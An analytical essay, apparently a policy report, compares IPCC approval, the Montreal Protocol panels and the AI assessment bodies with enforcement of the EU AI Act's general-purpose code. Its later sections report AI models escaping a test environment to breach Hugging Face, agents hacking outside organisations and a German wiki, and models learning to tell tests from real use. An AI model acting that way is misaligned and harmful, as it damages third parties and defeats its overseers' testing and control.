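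Different voting thresholds would have done little to help, because an objection that nobody raises has no effect under any threshold. The rules did not cause the imbalance in expertise. In 2014, independent reviewers advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could consult the NSA without depending on it.

The committee could have required whoever supplied an unexplained constant to publish how it was chosen. That rule might have worked, because Kelsey's question would then have needed a public answer in 2004. The American standard described a way for users to generate their own points verifiably, but it made this optional, and most products kept the points the NSA had supplied.

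## What does IPCC-style approval do to expert findings?

Standards committees try to agree on a rule, whereas scientists and governments at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) try to agree on what the research has found. The IPCC, which two UN agencies founded in 1988, does no research of its own. Hundreds of unpaid authors assess the published literature over a cycle of about seven years, and government delegates then approve a summary of their assessment.

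### How a finding reaches the summary

The procedures of the IPCC (2013) have five main steps:

1. Governments agree on an outline. They and observer organisations nominate experts, and the IPCC's elected leaders (the Bureau) choose the authors.
2. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it.
3. The authors revise the draft, and both experts and governments comment.
4. The authors finish the chapters and draft a short Summary for Policymakers, on which governments comment again in writing.
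5. Government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary line by line.

Governments influence the choice of authors but don't control it. The Bureau chose 721 authors from 2,858 nominees for the assessment that ended in 2023 (Crippa and Bayer, 2026, *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*). The expert review is open to almost anyone who declares relevant expertise. The 2021 report on the physical science drew about 78,000 comments, more than 300 for each of its 234 authors, and the IPCC published an answer to every comment. An answer can be as short as "Noted", but reviewers can at least see whether the authors accepted or rejected a point.

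Participants in the EU code could share and discuss each draft, but the chairs never published answers to their comments. The IPCC keeps its drafts confidential until the report is final, then publishes them with the comments and answers. That is too late for a reviewer to reopen an argument, but it lets researchers study what the authors did. IPCC reviewers also normally get eight weeks to comment, while the code's participants had between 14 and 27 days.

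### Approved summaries and accepted chapters

Governments examine some parts of a report much more closely than others.

| Text | What governments do |
|---|---|
| Summary for Policymakers | Approve it line by line |
| Longer part of the Synthesis Report, which combines the main reports | Adopt it section by section |
| Chapters and Technical Summary | Accept them as a whole |

According to an IPCC fact sheet (2018), acceptance means that governments consider the chapters "comprehensive, objective and balanced". They do not negotiate them sentence by sentence, which would hardly be possible in a report of over a thousand pages. But the approved summary can still affect the chapters, because the rules allow authors to change an accepted chapter to make it consistent with the summary.

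The approval meeting normally lasts about a week. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes what happens when delegates object to a sentence. The report's authors first explain the science or suggest new wording. If that fails, the chair sends those who disagree to a "huddle" in a corridor or to a more formal contact group, and they bring a proposal back to the full meeting. The sentence is then agreed, deleted or, rarely, approved with a note that some governments disagree.

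The authors have a strong position in these talks. QUNO, the Quakers' UN office, which observes the meetings, states that authors can refuse changes that would compromise "the integrity of the science". The written rules are weaker, requiring a summary to be consistent with the chapters and saying that the lead authors "should be consulted" about this. De Pryck explains that in practice the IPCC could not change a statement without the authors' consent unless it was willing to face severe criticism.

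IPCC-style approval protects the summary against false statements much better than against omissions. Suppose the draft summary states, in line with the underlying chapter, that a policy cut emissions by 10%. A government wants it to say instead that the policy had no clear effect. The authors can refuse, because that would contradict the chapter. But the government can also refuse to accept the original sentence, which may then be deleted. The remaining sentences are all true, but policymakers who read only the summary won't learn that the policy cut emissions by 10%.

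Authors can sometimes prevent a deletion by threatening to resign, though the threat works only if they use it rarely. The philosopher John Broome, an author of the 2014 reports, recalls that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the Synthesis Report. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative, and the two sides agreed on a text the next day.

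### Words with fixed probabilities

IPCC authors also have to describe uncertainty in a standard vocabulary, called calibrated language. One scale gives the probability that a statement is true:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | Over 99% |
| Very likely | Over 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% |
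| Exceptionally unlikely | Under 1% |

The other scale, from "very low" to "very high" confidence, combines the strength of the evidence with how much experts agree. Authors can express high confidence in a result when many good studies using different methods reach it. If only two small studies exist, confidence should be low even if they agree.

For example, a 2007 report stated that it was "very likely" that heat waves would continue to become more frequent. A delegate who wanted to change this to "likely" would have been asking to lower the minimum probability from 90% to 66%, and the authors could have demanded evidence for that. If the terms had no defined probabilities, the same edit might have looked like a matter of style. The EU code has no such scale, so two companies could both call a risk "moderate" and mean very different probabilities.

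Fixed definitions help the people who negotiate a text, but they don't ensure that readers understand it. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, gave 223 volunteers at an American university 13 sentences, most of them taken directly from the 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the probability the authors had meant, with lower and upper limits. One group saw only the words, and another could look at the IPCC's table at any time.

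Only 3% of the group without the table, and 6% of the group with it, gave a range for "very likely" that was entirely above 90%. That is a strict test, since about two-thirds of each group gave ranges that were partly right. But people tended to move the probabilities towards 50%, which made the science sound less certain than it was.

The same researchers then repeated the work on a much larger scale, surveying people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and found the same pattern everywhere (Budescu, Por and colleagues, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, 2014). The average estimate for "very likely" was 62%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Printing the numbers beside the words raised the share of correct readings from 27% to 40%, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma, who reported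 on the study for a science news site.

In *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, a paper for an IPCC meeting, Budescu (2016) recommended always printing the probability range alongside terms such as "likely", and letting authors narrow the range when the evidence allowed. He also wanted to move the boundaries of the ranges closer to how people ordinarily use the words. The IPCC's 2021 summary still put the ranges in a footnote.

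These experiments tested the public, and officials who work with the reports every day probably do better. But *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency*, a 2025 study, found that politicians as well as members of the public misjudged how soon global emissions would have to peak.

A more basic problem is that IPCC authors calculate likelihoods with two kinds of statistics that define probability in incompatible ways (Dethier 2023, *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*). Dethier concludes that a term such as "likely" expresses only how well the evidence fits a statement according to some accepted method. A regulator that tied a legal consequence to "likely" would therefore also have to specify the method.

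### What governments add and remove

The best measurement of how approval changes a text comes from Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. They compared the drafts governments received with the final versions of eight summaries from the 2007 and 2013–2014 assessments. Every summary got longer, by 17% to 53%.

They also classified all 886 revisions to the 2014 summary on climate impacts. The summary's authors made 598 of these before the approval meeting in response to written comments, mostly to improve clarity, scientific rigour and explanation. The other 288 came during the meeting. These more often added examples or made a finding more relevant to policy. Only 6% of the purposes that the researchers assigned to these revisions were to change how heavily a finding was qualified.

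This is good evidence that governments do more than weaken summaries, but it has two limitations. Christopher Field, one of the researchers, had co-chaired the group that wrote the impacts summary, so he was partly judging his own work. The team argued that it needed his inside knowledge to classify the revisions, which is reasonable, but outsiders might have classified some differently. Length is also a poor measure of a summary's strength. The 2014 summary on mitigation (cutting emissions) grew by 27% but lost three figures.

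Crippa and Bayer studied the earlier stage of written comments. They collected 4,954 government comments on the draft of the 2022 mitigation summary and analysed about three-quarters of them in detail. On average, authors incorporated 31% of a government's comments, and 8% led to a deletion.

Authors were also more likely to accept comments from the government of the country where they worked. In the statistical model, a comment's chance of being accepted rose from 43% if none of the responsible academics worked in that country to 63% if about a third did. Crippa and Bayer suspect that career incentives explain this, since governments fund research and fill prestigious posts, but their own experiment does not support that explanation. When they asked IPCC authors to judge invented comments labelled with different countries, academics did not favour comments from their own country. The sample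 was too small to be conclusive, and authors who answer alone in a survey may be more careful than teams working on a real report. Still, the results from the real comments suggest that giving experts control of the text doesn't remove national influence.

Governments differ greatly in how much they use these opportunities. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of the meetings, counts recorded interventions during the approval of the three main reports in 2021 and 2022. The EU and its member countries made 24% of them, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%. Most countries that have attended the final approval meetings sent one person on average, and a small delegation can't follow several contact groups at once. Civil society groups had the same difficulty with the EU code.

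### The emissions figures that disappeared

The clearest case of dilution comes from Berlin in April 2014, where delegates from 107 governments met to approve the mitigation summary. The draft included figures showing emissions by country income group. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and a central question was whether fast-growing economies such as China should have duties like those of rich countries.

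According to Broome, as reported in Climate Home News' *Saudis accused of deleting part of UN climate science report*, a coalition led by Saudi Arabia insisted in the early hours of the last day on deleting every figure that used income groups. Mach and colleagues count three figures and ten further panels cut from the summary, all showing emissions by region or income. In *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations*, Bayer and Crippa (2025) think governments very probably feared setting a precedent for new obligations to cut emissions or pay for climate action.

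Governments also cut most of the section on international cooperation, and some of the authors in Berlin joked that the result should be called a summary *by* policymakers. Robert Stavins, who led the chapter behind the section, wrote that removing whatever made any one government uncomfortable meant deleting almost 75% of the text (National Geographic, 2014). Mach and colleagues measured a cut of 66%, from 677 words to 233.

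The final summary was less informative than the draft, so this was dilution by the definition used for the EU code. But no government changed the underlying findings. In Resources' *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, Stavins himself stressed that the 15 chapters and the Technical Summary were untouched. Anyone who knew about the deleted material could look for it in those longer texts.

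A controversial finding can survive the approval process. In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed a passage on the "carbon budget", the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given limit. Its authors had expected resistance and prepared the evidence for each sentence, according to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the concept developed. The passage was among the last parts of the summary to be approved, but the text on cumulative emissions grew by 90%, by Mach and colleagues' count.

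The two cases may differ in what the authors could defend as science. The warming caused by a tonne of carbon dioxide is a physical quantity. Country income groups are categories that people chose, so a government can argue that they are political even if every number in the figure is right. AI assessments will face the same difficulty. A finding about how often a model completes a cyberattack should be easier to defend than a chart that ranks companies by how dangerous their models are.

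### Does approval commit governments to the findings?

Defenders of approval argue that the losses are worth it because a government that has agreed to every sentence can't easily dispute the science later. Field calls the process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. Negotiators at the UN climate talks generally treat approved statements as settled, and campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in court. Scientists might publish a clearer report on their own, but a minister could dismiss it as the opinion of some academics.

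Approval can make it embarrassing for a government to reject a finding, but can't stop the government from doing so. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, then stated for the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the next climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report.

Consensus also gives governments power over when a report appears. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that in October 2025 they again failed to agree on a timetable for the next assessment. Many wanted the main reports in time for the 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to examine them. AI tests can become outdated within months, so delaying an AI report could do more damage than deleting a figure from it.

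### Findings are not obligations

The IPCC sets no obligations, which is the main limit of any comparison with the EU code. SWP's *Knowledge Politics in the Context of International Climate Negotiations* explains that IPCC summaries describe evidence and possible scenarios but make no recommendations. An IPCC report can estimate the damage at 2°C of warming, but it can't set a limit on a country's emissions. IPCC authors therefore never have to decide how much risk is acceptable, a question the EU code left to companies.

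Line-by-line approval is unlikely to work better for binding rules. Governments fought over the Berlin figures because those figures might one day lead to an obligation. They would have had a much stronger reason to block text that imposed the obligation itself.

One kind of IPCC document can become part of a legal duty. The IPCC's methodology reports explain how to calculate a country's greenhouse gas emissions, and the Paris Agreement's rules require countries to use the 2006 guidelines when they report theirs. Experts chose the method, and governments made it compulsory in a separate decision. A similar separation could work for AI tests, since people can agree on how to measure a model's abilities without agreeing on what score is too high.

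### The Montreal Protocol's panels

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, went further by connecting expert assessment to binding limits. Bayer and Crippa note that policymakers were pushed to act once scientists had shown that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were the main cause of ozone loss. But the science was still uncertain in 1987, so developed countries at first agreed only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

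The treaty included a way to tighten those limits. Its members must reassess them at least every four years, using information from expert panels that they convene beforehand. One panel now covers the science of the ozone layer, another covers the effects of its loss on health and the environment, and a third covers technology and costs. Governments do not approve these panels' reports line by line.

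The treaty's members decide what to do about the findings. To cut a substance the treaty already covers, they can adopt an "adjustment", which binds every member without a new round of ratification. They are supposed to seek consensus, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. After the panels' first assessment, members agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries forward to 1996.

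The panels also help decide exceptions. Developed countries had to stop most uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages ozone, by 2005. A government could request an exemption if farmers had no technically and economically feasible alternative and losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market. If it asked for 100 tonnes for strawberry fields, for example, a committee of specialists would check whether alternatives worked in those soils and might recommend 60 tonnes. The treaty's members would then decide. They had also set the criteria, which involved a value judgement about how much disruption farmers should bear. The specialists mainly assessed whether the criteria applied.

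Many of the technology panel's experts worked for companies that used the chemicals, including electronics firms that cleaned circuit boards with CFCs. That was a potential conflict of interest, but these companies knew which substitutes worked, and many could switch without losing their main business. An AI developer that helps assess limits on its own models has much more at stake.

By 2022, countries had phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting substances controlled under the Montreal Protocol, and the treaty's science panel expected the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. The design of the panels was only one reason for this success, because the problem was also unusually manageable. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and substitutes became available. Regulators could also measure what they were limiting in tonnes, while AI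 harm has no measure that simple.

### The AI bodies built on this model

Two international bodies now assess research on AI in roughly the way the IPCC assesses climate research, but neither has copied line-by-line approval.

| Body | Who chooses the experts? | Who controls the final text? | What follows from a finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Its Bureau, mostly from nominees | Authors for the chapters; governments and authors together for the summary | No obligation |
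| Montreal Protocol panels | Mainly the treaty's members and the panels' leaders | The experts | Members must review the limits and can change them |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair chooses the writers; governments nominate advisers | The chair and writers | No obligation |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The panel | Discussion at a yearly UN meeting |

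The International AI Safety Report grew out of the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, and the first full report followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers have full discretion over the content. The report makes no policy recommendations.

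Two shorter updates came out in late 2025, followed by a second full report in February 2026. The full report described a gap between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in use, and warned that models had become better at distinguishing testing from use. No company or government could delete that finding, though companies whose models perform well in tests may not welcome it.

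The drawback of this independence is that the United States, which had supported the first report, was able to withhold its support from the second without arguing over any of the text. Under the IPCC's rules, American delegates would have had to negotiate with the writers to get changes, and they might then have accepted most of the text or removed the parts they disliked. Approval did little to commit the United States to the 2018 climate report, so the writers probably lost less by keeping control than the IPCC's defenders would expect.

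Bengio also chaired one of the groups that wrote the EU code's safety chapter. The drafters considered, among other things, whether major international reports recognized a risk when deciding whether to cover it, so an assessment with no legal force could still influence an obligation, though the chairs had wide discretion over how to use it.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer. The panel covers only non-military AI, and its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", much like an IPCC summary. Governments can question its co-chairs at the General Assembly, but the panel's rules give them no power to approve the report's wording.

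Governments voted on the panel's membership instead. More than 2,600 people applied, and the Secretary-General proposed a list of 40. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. Under a consensus rule, the American objection alone could have stopped the panel from starting. The General Assembly wanted the first report for a meeting in Geneva in July, which left the members about five months. IPCC authors spend longer than that on reviews alone, so the panel could not have offered nearly as much scrutiny in that time.

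Both AI bodies also depend on AI companies for much of the evidence about the most advanced models, a problem that climate scientists mostly avoid. IPCC authors work largely from published research that others can check, but an expert can't assess a test result that a company keeps to itself. Bayer and Crippa list AI among the technical fields in which international organisations need so much information from governments that they are hard to shield from political influence. For AI, the same argument applies at least as strongly to companies.

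No one is required to act on the findings of the International AI Safety Report or the UN panel, either. The EU's scientific panel can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but that panel is part of a system for enforcing a law. Members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, must reconsider their limits every few years in light of what their experts report.

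## Who fills in what the code left open?

The thousand participants in the EU code don't meet again whenever a signatory wonders what "appropriate" or "adequate" requires, unlike members of the Montreal Protocol, who meet to decide when to tighten a limit. The signatory first interprets the word itself, in its own documents. The AI Office, a panel of scientists, standards bodies and the courts can then influence or overrule that interpretation, though their powers differ greatly. Only the AI Office is publicly known to have used its powers since enforcement began on 2 August 2026.

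### The companies' reading comes first

A signatory answers most of the open questions in its Safety and Security Framework, including where its risk tiers begin. The code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires the company to reassess its framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. The company must check whether its measures suit the models it expects to have over the next year and whether it followed its own rules. If it broke them, it must record when and why.

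These private answers also affect other companies. "Best practice" in the code depends on what the leading providers accept, so a few companies partly determine what the term means for all signatories. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI publicly explained how its safety work matched the code. Such an account shows the regulator what the company considers sufficient and gives smaller signatories an example to copy.

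The signatories also meet with the AI Office as a group. The AI Act gives this group no power to change the code or declare a company compliant, so its influence is informal, but it could still be considerable. If the companies and the Office agree in a meeting on how long a test should run, that may become normal practice before anyone outside the group knows it was discussed. The provider workshops had the same weakness while the code was being drafted.

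### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office prefers to start with a conversation. According to an FAQ summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, "technical compliance dialogues" are its primary tool, and it will use formal powers where they prove insufficient. Those powers come from four articles of the Act:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
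- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with technical access to the model.
- Article 93 lets it request changes, including the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model.
- Article 101 lets the Commission impose fines, including for refusing information or access.

To check compliance, the Office may evaluate a model only if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It can request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

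Article 93 also allows a settlement. If a company offers commitments during talks about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Suppose the Office doubts the ten-point safety margin of Tarn, the invented provider that released its model after a 40% score. Tarn could offer a 20-point margin, and the Commission could make it binding. That would be far more exact than the code's "appropriate" margin, but it would apply only to Tarn, and nobody else would have taken part in the negotiation.

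### Alerts, standards and court rulings

The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk duties. The alert must give reasons, and it allows the Office to open an evaluation but doesn't oblige it to. The panel's main power is therefore to bring a problem to the Office's attention with a written argument that is awkward to ignore. The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It is unclear whether the panel has issued an alert yet.

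A harmonised standard for general-purpose models would give providers the presumption of conformity that the code does not, so they could follow the standard instead of the code on whatever the standard covered. Such a standard probably won't come soon, given the delays to the standards for high-risk systems.

Courts can overrule both the AI Office and the companies. A provider can challenge a fine before the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it, and a judgment on what "state of the art" means would bind everyone. But courts can only rule on disputes brought before them, so if companies and the Office settle their differences through dialogues and commitments, the courts may not interpret the most important terms for years.

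### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as a representative for providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026. Two days later, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Commissioner Virkkunen had confirmed the Commission used its new powers for the first time that week. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She did not name the companies.

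Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler infers from the requests that the Office expected companies to have already checked which rules applied to them, prepared their documentation, and either signed the code or complied with its three chapters "another way". But a company that hasn't signed must comply with the Act, not with the code's chapters. The wording is Mätzler's and may not be the Office's. If the Office does think this way, it already measures every company against the voluntary code.

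The Commission's tone hardened in September, after further incidents involving AI agents became public. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to "get their house in order" and mentioned possible recalls in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Office's requests concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". The two companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient. It is unclear whether the requests were new or the ones from August.

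The mention of external evaluation matters because critics of the code had argued that the Act contains no such duty. Asking about it doesn't settle that argument, but it suggests that the Office considers outside testing relevant to compliance. No finding of a breach or fine had become public by early December. The main dispute so far is among lawyers over whether the Act covers these incidents at all, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

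### A checklist for Measure 8.1

On 28 October 2026, the Commission published a report on one of the code's vaguer passages. Commitment 8 concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define four responsibilities "clearly" and allocate them across the organisation:

| Responsibility | What the person or body does | The code's suggested holder |
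|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervises how the company manages risk | A board committee or other independent body |
| Ownership | Manages the risks and responds to incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helps with risk management and checks it | At least one executive who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Tells the board whether the process works | Internal audit or a similar function |

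A company that adopts all the suggested arrangements, "as appropriate" for its risks, is presumed to fulfil the measure. It may choose other arrangements if they suit its structure. The text is detailed, but a company can still dispute what makes a body independent, how much assurance is appropriate, and when a different structure is good enough.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how providers should interpret Commitment 8 and what they should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest" there. It uses three standard methods of legal interpretation: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also applies the EU law principles of proportionality (a duty should not demand more than its aim requires) and *effet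 utile* (a provision should be read so that it has a practical effect).

These methods can make a vague duty more exact, as an invented case shows. Halden, the provider that held its model back, gives the monitoring job to a chief risk officer on its executive board. She doesn't run research or products, but she sees only summaries of the test results, and her bonus depends on launch dates.

Under the ordinary meaning of Measure 8.1, Halden has done nothing wrong, since the officer is an executive with no responsibility for products. The surrounding text is less favourable to Halden. Measure 8.2 requires the company to give such people appropriate "access to information and knowledge", and Measure 8.3 lists incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking as a sign of a healthy culture. The roles are presumably separated so that somebody can oppose a release without being worse off, and the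 bonus defeats that purpose. For the separation to have any practical effect, Halden has to change the officer's pay. Proportionality could lead to a different answer for a very small company, and the code doesn't repeat the ban on combining the two jobs when it describes what small firms should do.

Two checklist questions follow from this reasoning, and an inspector could answer both with yes or no. Does the risk officer see full test results before the release decision? Does any of her pay depend on the release?

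The Commission's report also compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries. Aviation shows what such a comparison can add. European rules require an airline to appoint an "accountable manager" with the authority to ensure that the company can pay for its safety obligations. A comparable AI rule would require the person responsible for a risk to have the authority to approve spending on it, which is much easier to check than whether resources are "appropriate". The report uses the legal analysis and industry practice to set priorities for each of the three measures and to provide a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

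All this took place without another mass consultation. The checklist contains recommendations, so it does not bind companies by itself. But signatories agreed to read the safety chapter in line with AI Office guidance on the Act, and it is unclear whether a report that the Commission publishes in this form counts as such guidance. If it does, a signatory that ignores the checklist will need a good explanation. Even if it doesn't, the Office's staff can use the checklist as a list of questions for their next dialogue.

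The method works better for Measure 8.1 than for Measure 4.1, on acceptable risk. The text of Measure 8.1 already names the roles, and boards, auditors and risk officers exist in every large industry, so there is a lot of experience to borrow. For Measure 4.1, neither the ordinary meaning of "acceptable" nor the purpose of preventing systemic harm yields a number. A regulator could borrow risk limits from nuclear power or aviation, but it would then be choosing how much danger the public should bear and presenting the choice as interpretation.

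### The July 2026 incident and the duty to report

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without identifying the model behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, were responsible. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives both dates.

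Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). But on 31 July a Commission official told reporters that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public, according to the unsigned article *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*.

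The two accounts are compatible if the Commission knew of the incident and Parliament did not. The code allows for that, since it requires signatories to report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities, but not to Parliament or the public. Benifei could therefore have learned of the incident from a blog even if OpenAI had fully followed the code.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI had to report at all. Article 55 requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exclusion probably puts the incident outside the reporting rules. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance in effect counters, in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, so its provider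 had a duty to report.

The reply is the better argument for this incident, even though OpenAI attributed most of the responsibility to the unreleased model (The Next Web, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The code's deadlines apply if a signatory's model led to the harm "directly or indirectly", so it need not have been the main cause. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) also consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. The obvious problem case would be a breach involving only an unreleased model.

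The code covers more than the Act in such a case. Its signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which its recitals say includes development before release. But the code can't extend the law. If a signatory didn't report an incident with an unreleased model, the AI Office could say the company had broken its commitment, while the company could answer that Article 55 never applied and that the Commission had no grounds for a fine.

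The code also goes further than the Act on what counts as serious. The Act's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't mention hacking, although a bad enough breach could qualify as harm to property. The code lists a "serious cybersecurity breach" separately and allows five days for the first report.

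That period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. If OpenAI had learned this on 16 July, the initial report would have been due by 21 July, the day it publicly disclosed the incident. The initial report must cover seven matters, including the harm, the victim, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response, so a phone call to the Commission would not have been enough. The root cause analysis can follow. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. It is unclear when OpenAI identified its models and what its first notice contained, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the deadline.

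Later incidents showed how vague the word "serious" was. Independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm an attempt to exploit security flaws. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that the company had filed no formal incident report. The article suggested that OpenAI might be reading the duty to report narrowly.

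Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI filed a report on another incident, in which its agents took over a German-language website. The Next Web, citing the Commission, wrote that it had, while Euractiv wrote eleven days later that it had not. Outside researchers discovered that incident too. A five-day deadline does little good if the company doesn't notice the incident or decides that it wasn't serious.

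A failed attack may also go unreported, because the code does not require a separate report for a "near miss". A company may have to update its Model Report after one, but only if the near miss seriously undermines its case that the risk is acceptable, which the company itself judges first. If it does have to update the report, it must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it.

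The Commission tried to make the duty more concrete by publishing a reporting template in November 2025, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes. A template can standardise what a report contains, but it helps much less with deciding whether to send one. To decide that, companies need worked examples of incidents that do and don't qualify.

### What the chairs asked for

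The safety chairs expected gaps like these. In their July 2025 closing statement, they told the Commission what it would need to do after publication.

| Request | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular reviews, for example every two years | The AI Office intends to review the code at least that often |
| Emergency updates in rare cases, effective immediately | No procedure publicly known |
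| Continuous guidance on how to comply | Guidelines, an FAQ, a reporting template and the report on Commitment 8 |
| 100 staff in the AI safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall | 36 people in the unit enforcing the rules in July |
| A technical foresight unit | No unit publicly known, but the Office has begun to take stock of new developments |
| A dedicated channel for whistleblowers | Launched |

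The Next Web reported a staff of 36 just before enforcement began, about a third of what the chairs wanted, if both figures refer to the same unit. The chairs had also asked for higher pay, active headhunting and faster recruitment, following the example of the UK's AI Security Institute. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

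The chairs wanted a foresight unit because urgent deadlines meant it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the Office. In November 2026 the Office presented a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, so somebody is evidently doing part of this work. Whether they can keep doing it during an investigation depends on how many other duties they have.

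The first two-yearly review should come by July 2027. The chairs thought it should include independent experts and other stakeholders but could be less thorough than the original drafting. Emergency updates are more difficult, because a voluntary text can't easily bind a company that hasn't accepted it, and the company may withdraw if it dislikes the change. Guidance avoids this problem, so the Office has a good practical reason to use it instead of amending the text, even when a change is large enough to deserve a public draft.

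### Precision before or after signature

A small regulator sometimes settles details faster than a large assembly would, but not always. The reporting template appeared about four months after the code. The report on Commitment 8 took more than 15 months to appear, longer than writing the whole code, and it covers only one of the ten commitments in the safety chapter. The regulator can at least choose which problem to solve first, while the chairs had to finish everything at the same time.

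The AI Office also has better evidence than the thousand participants, who never saw the unredacted frameworks, test results and incident reports it receives. If five companies use five different safety margins, the Office can check which ones later proved too small. The Office's difficulty is handling the workload. If 15 providers each update the report on their most capable model every six months, the Office receives 30 reports a year, fewer than one for each of 36 employees. With 100 providers it would receive 200, and the same employees also have to read frameworks, investigate incidents and write guidance.

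The Commission is more accountable than the chairs in one respect. It has to defend its decisions in court and answer questions from Parliament, whereas the chairs' responsibility for the text ended when they handed it over. But judicial review benefits the companies most. A provider can challenge a fine, while a charity that thinks the Office's guidance is too weak would usually struggle to show that it is affected directly and individually enough to sue. European groups also have no equivalent of the lawsuits that American groups brought against the EPA for missing deadlines.

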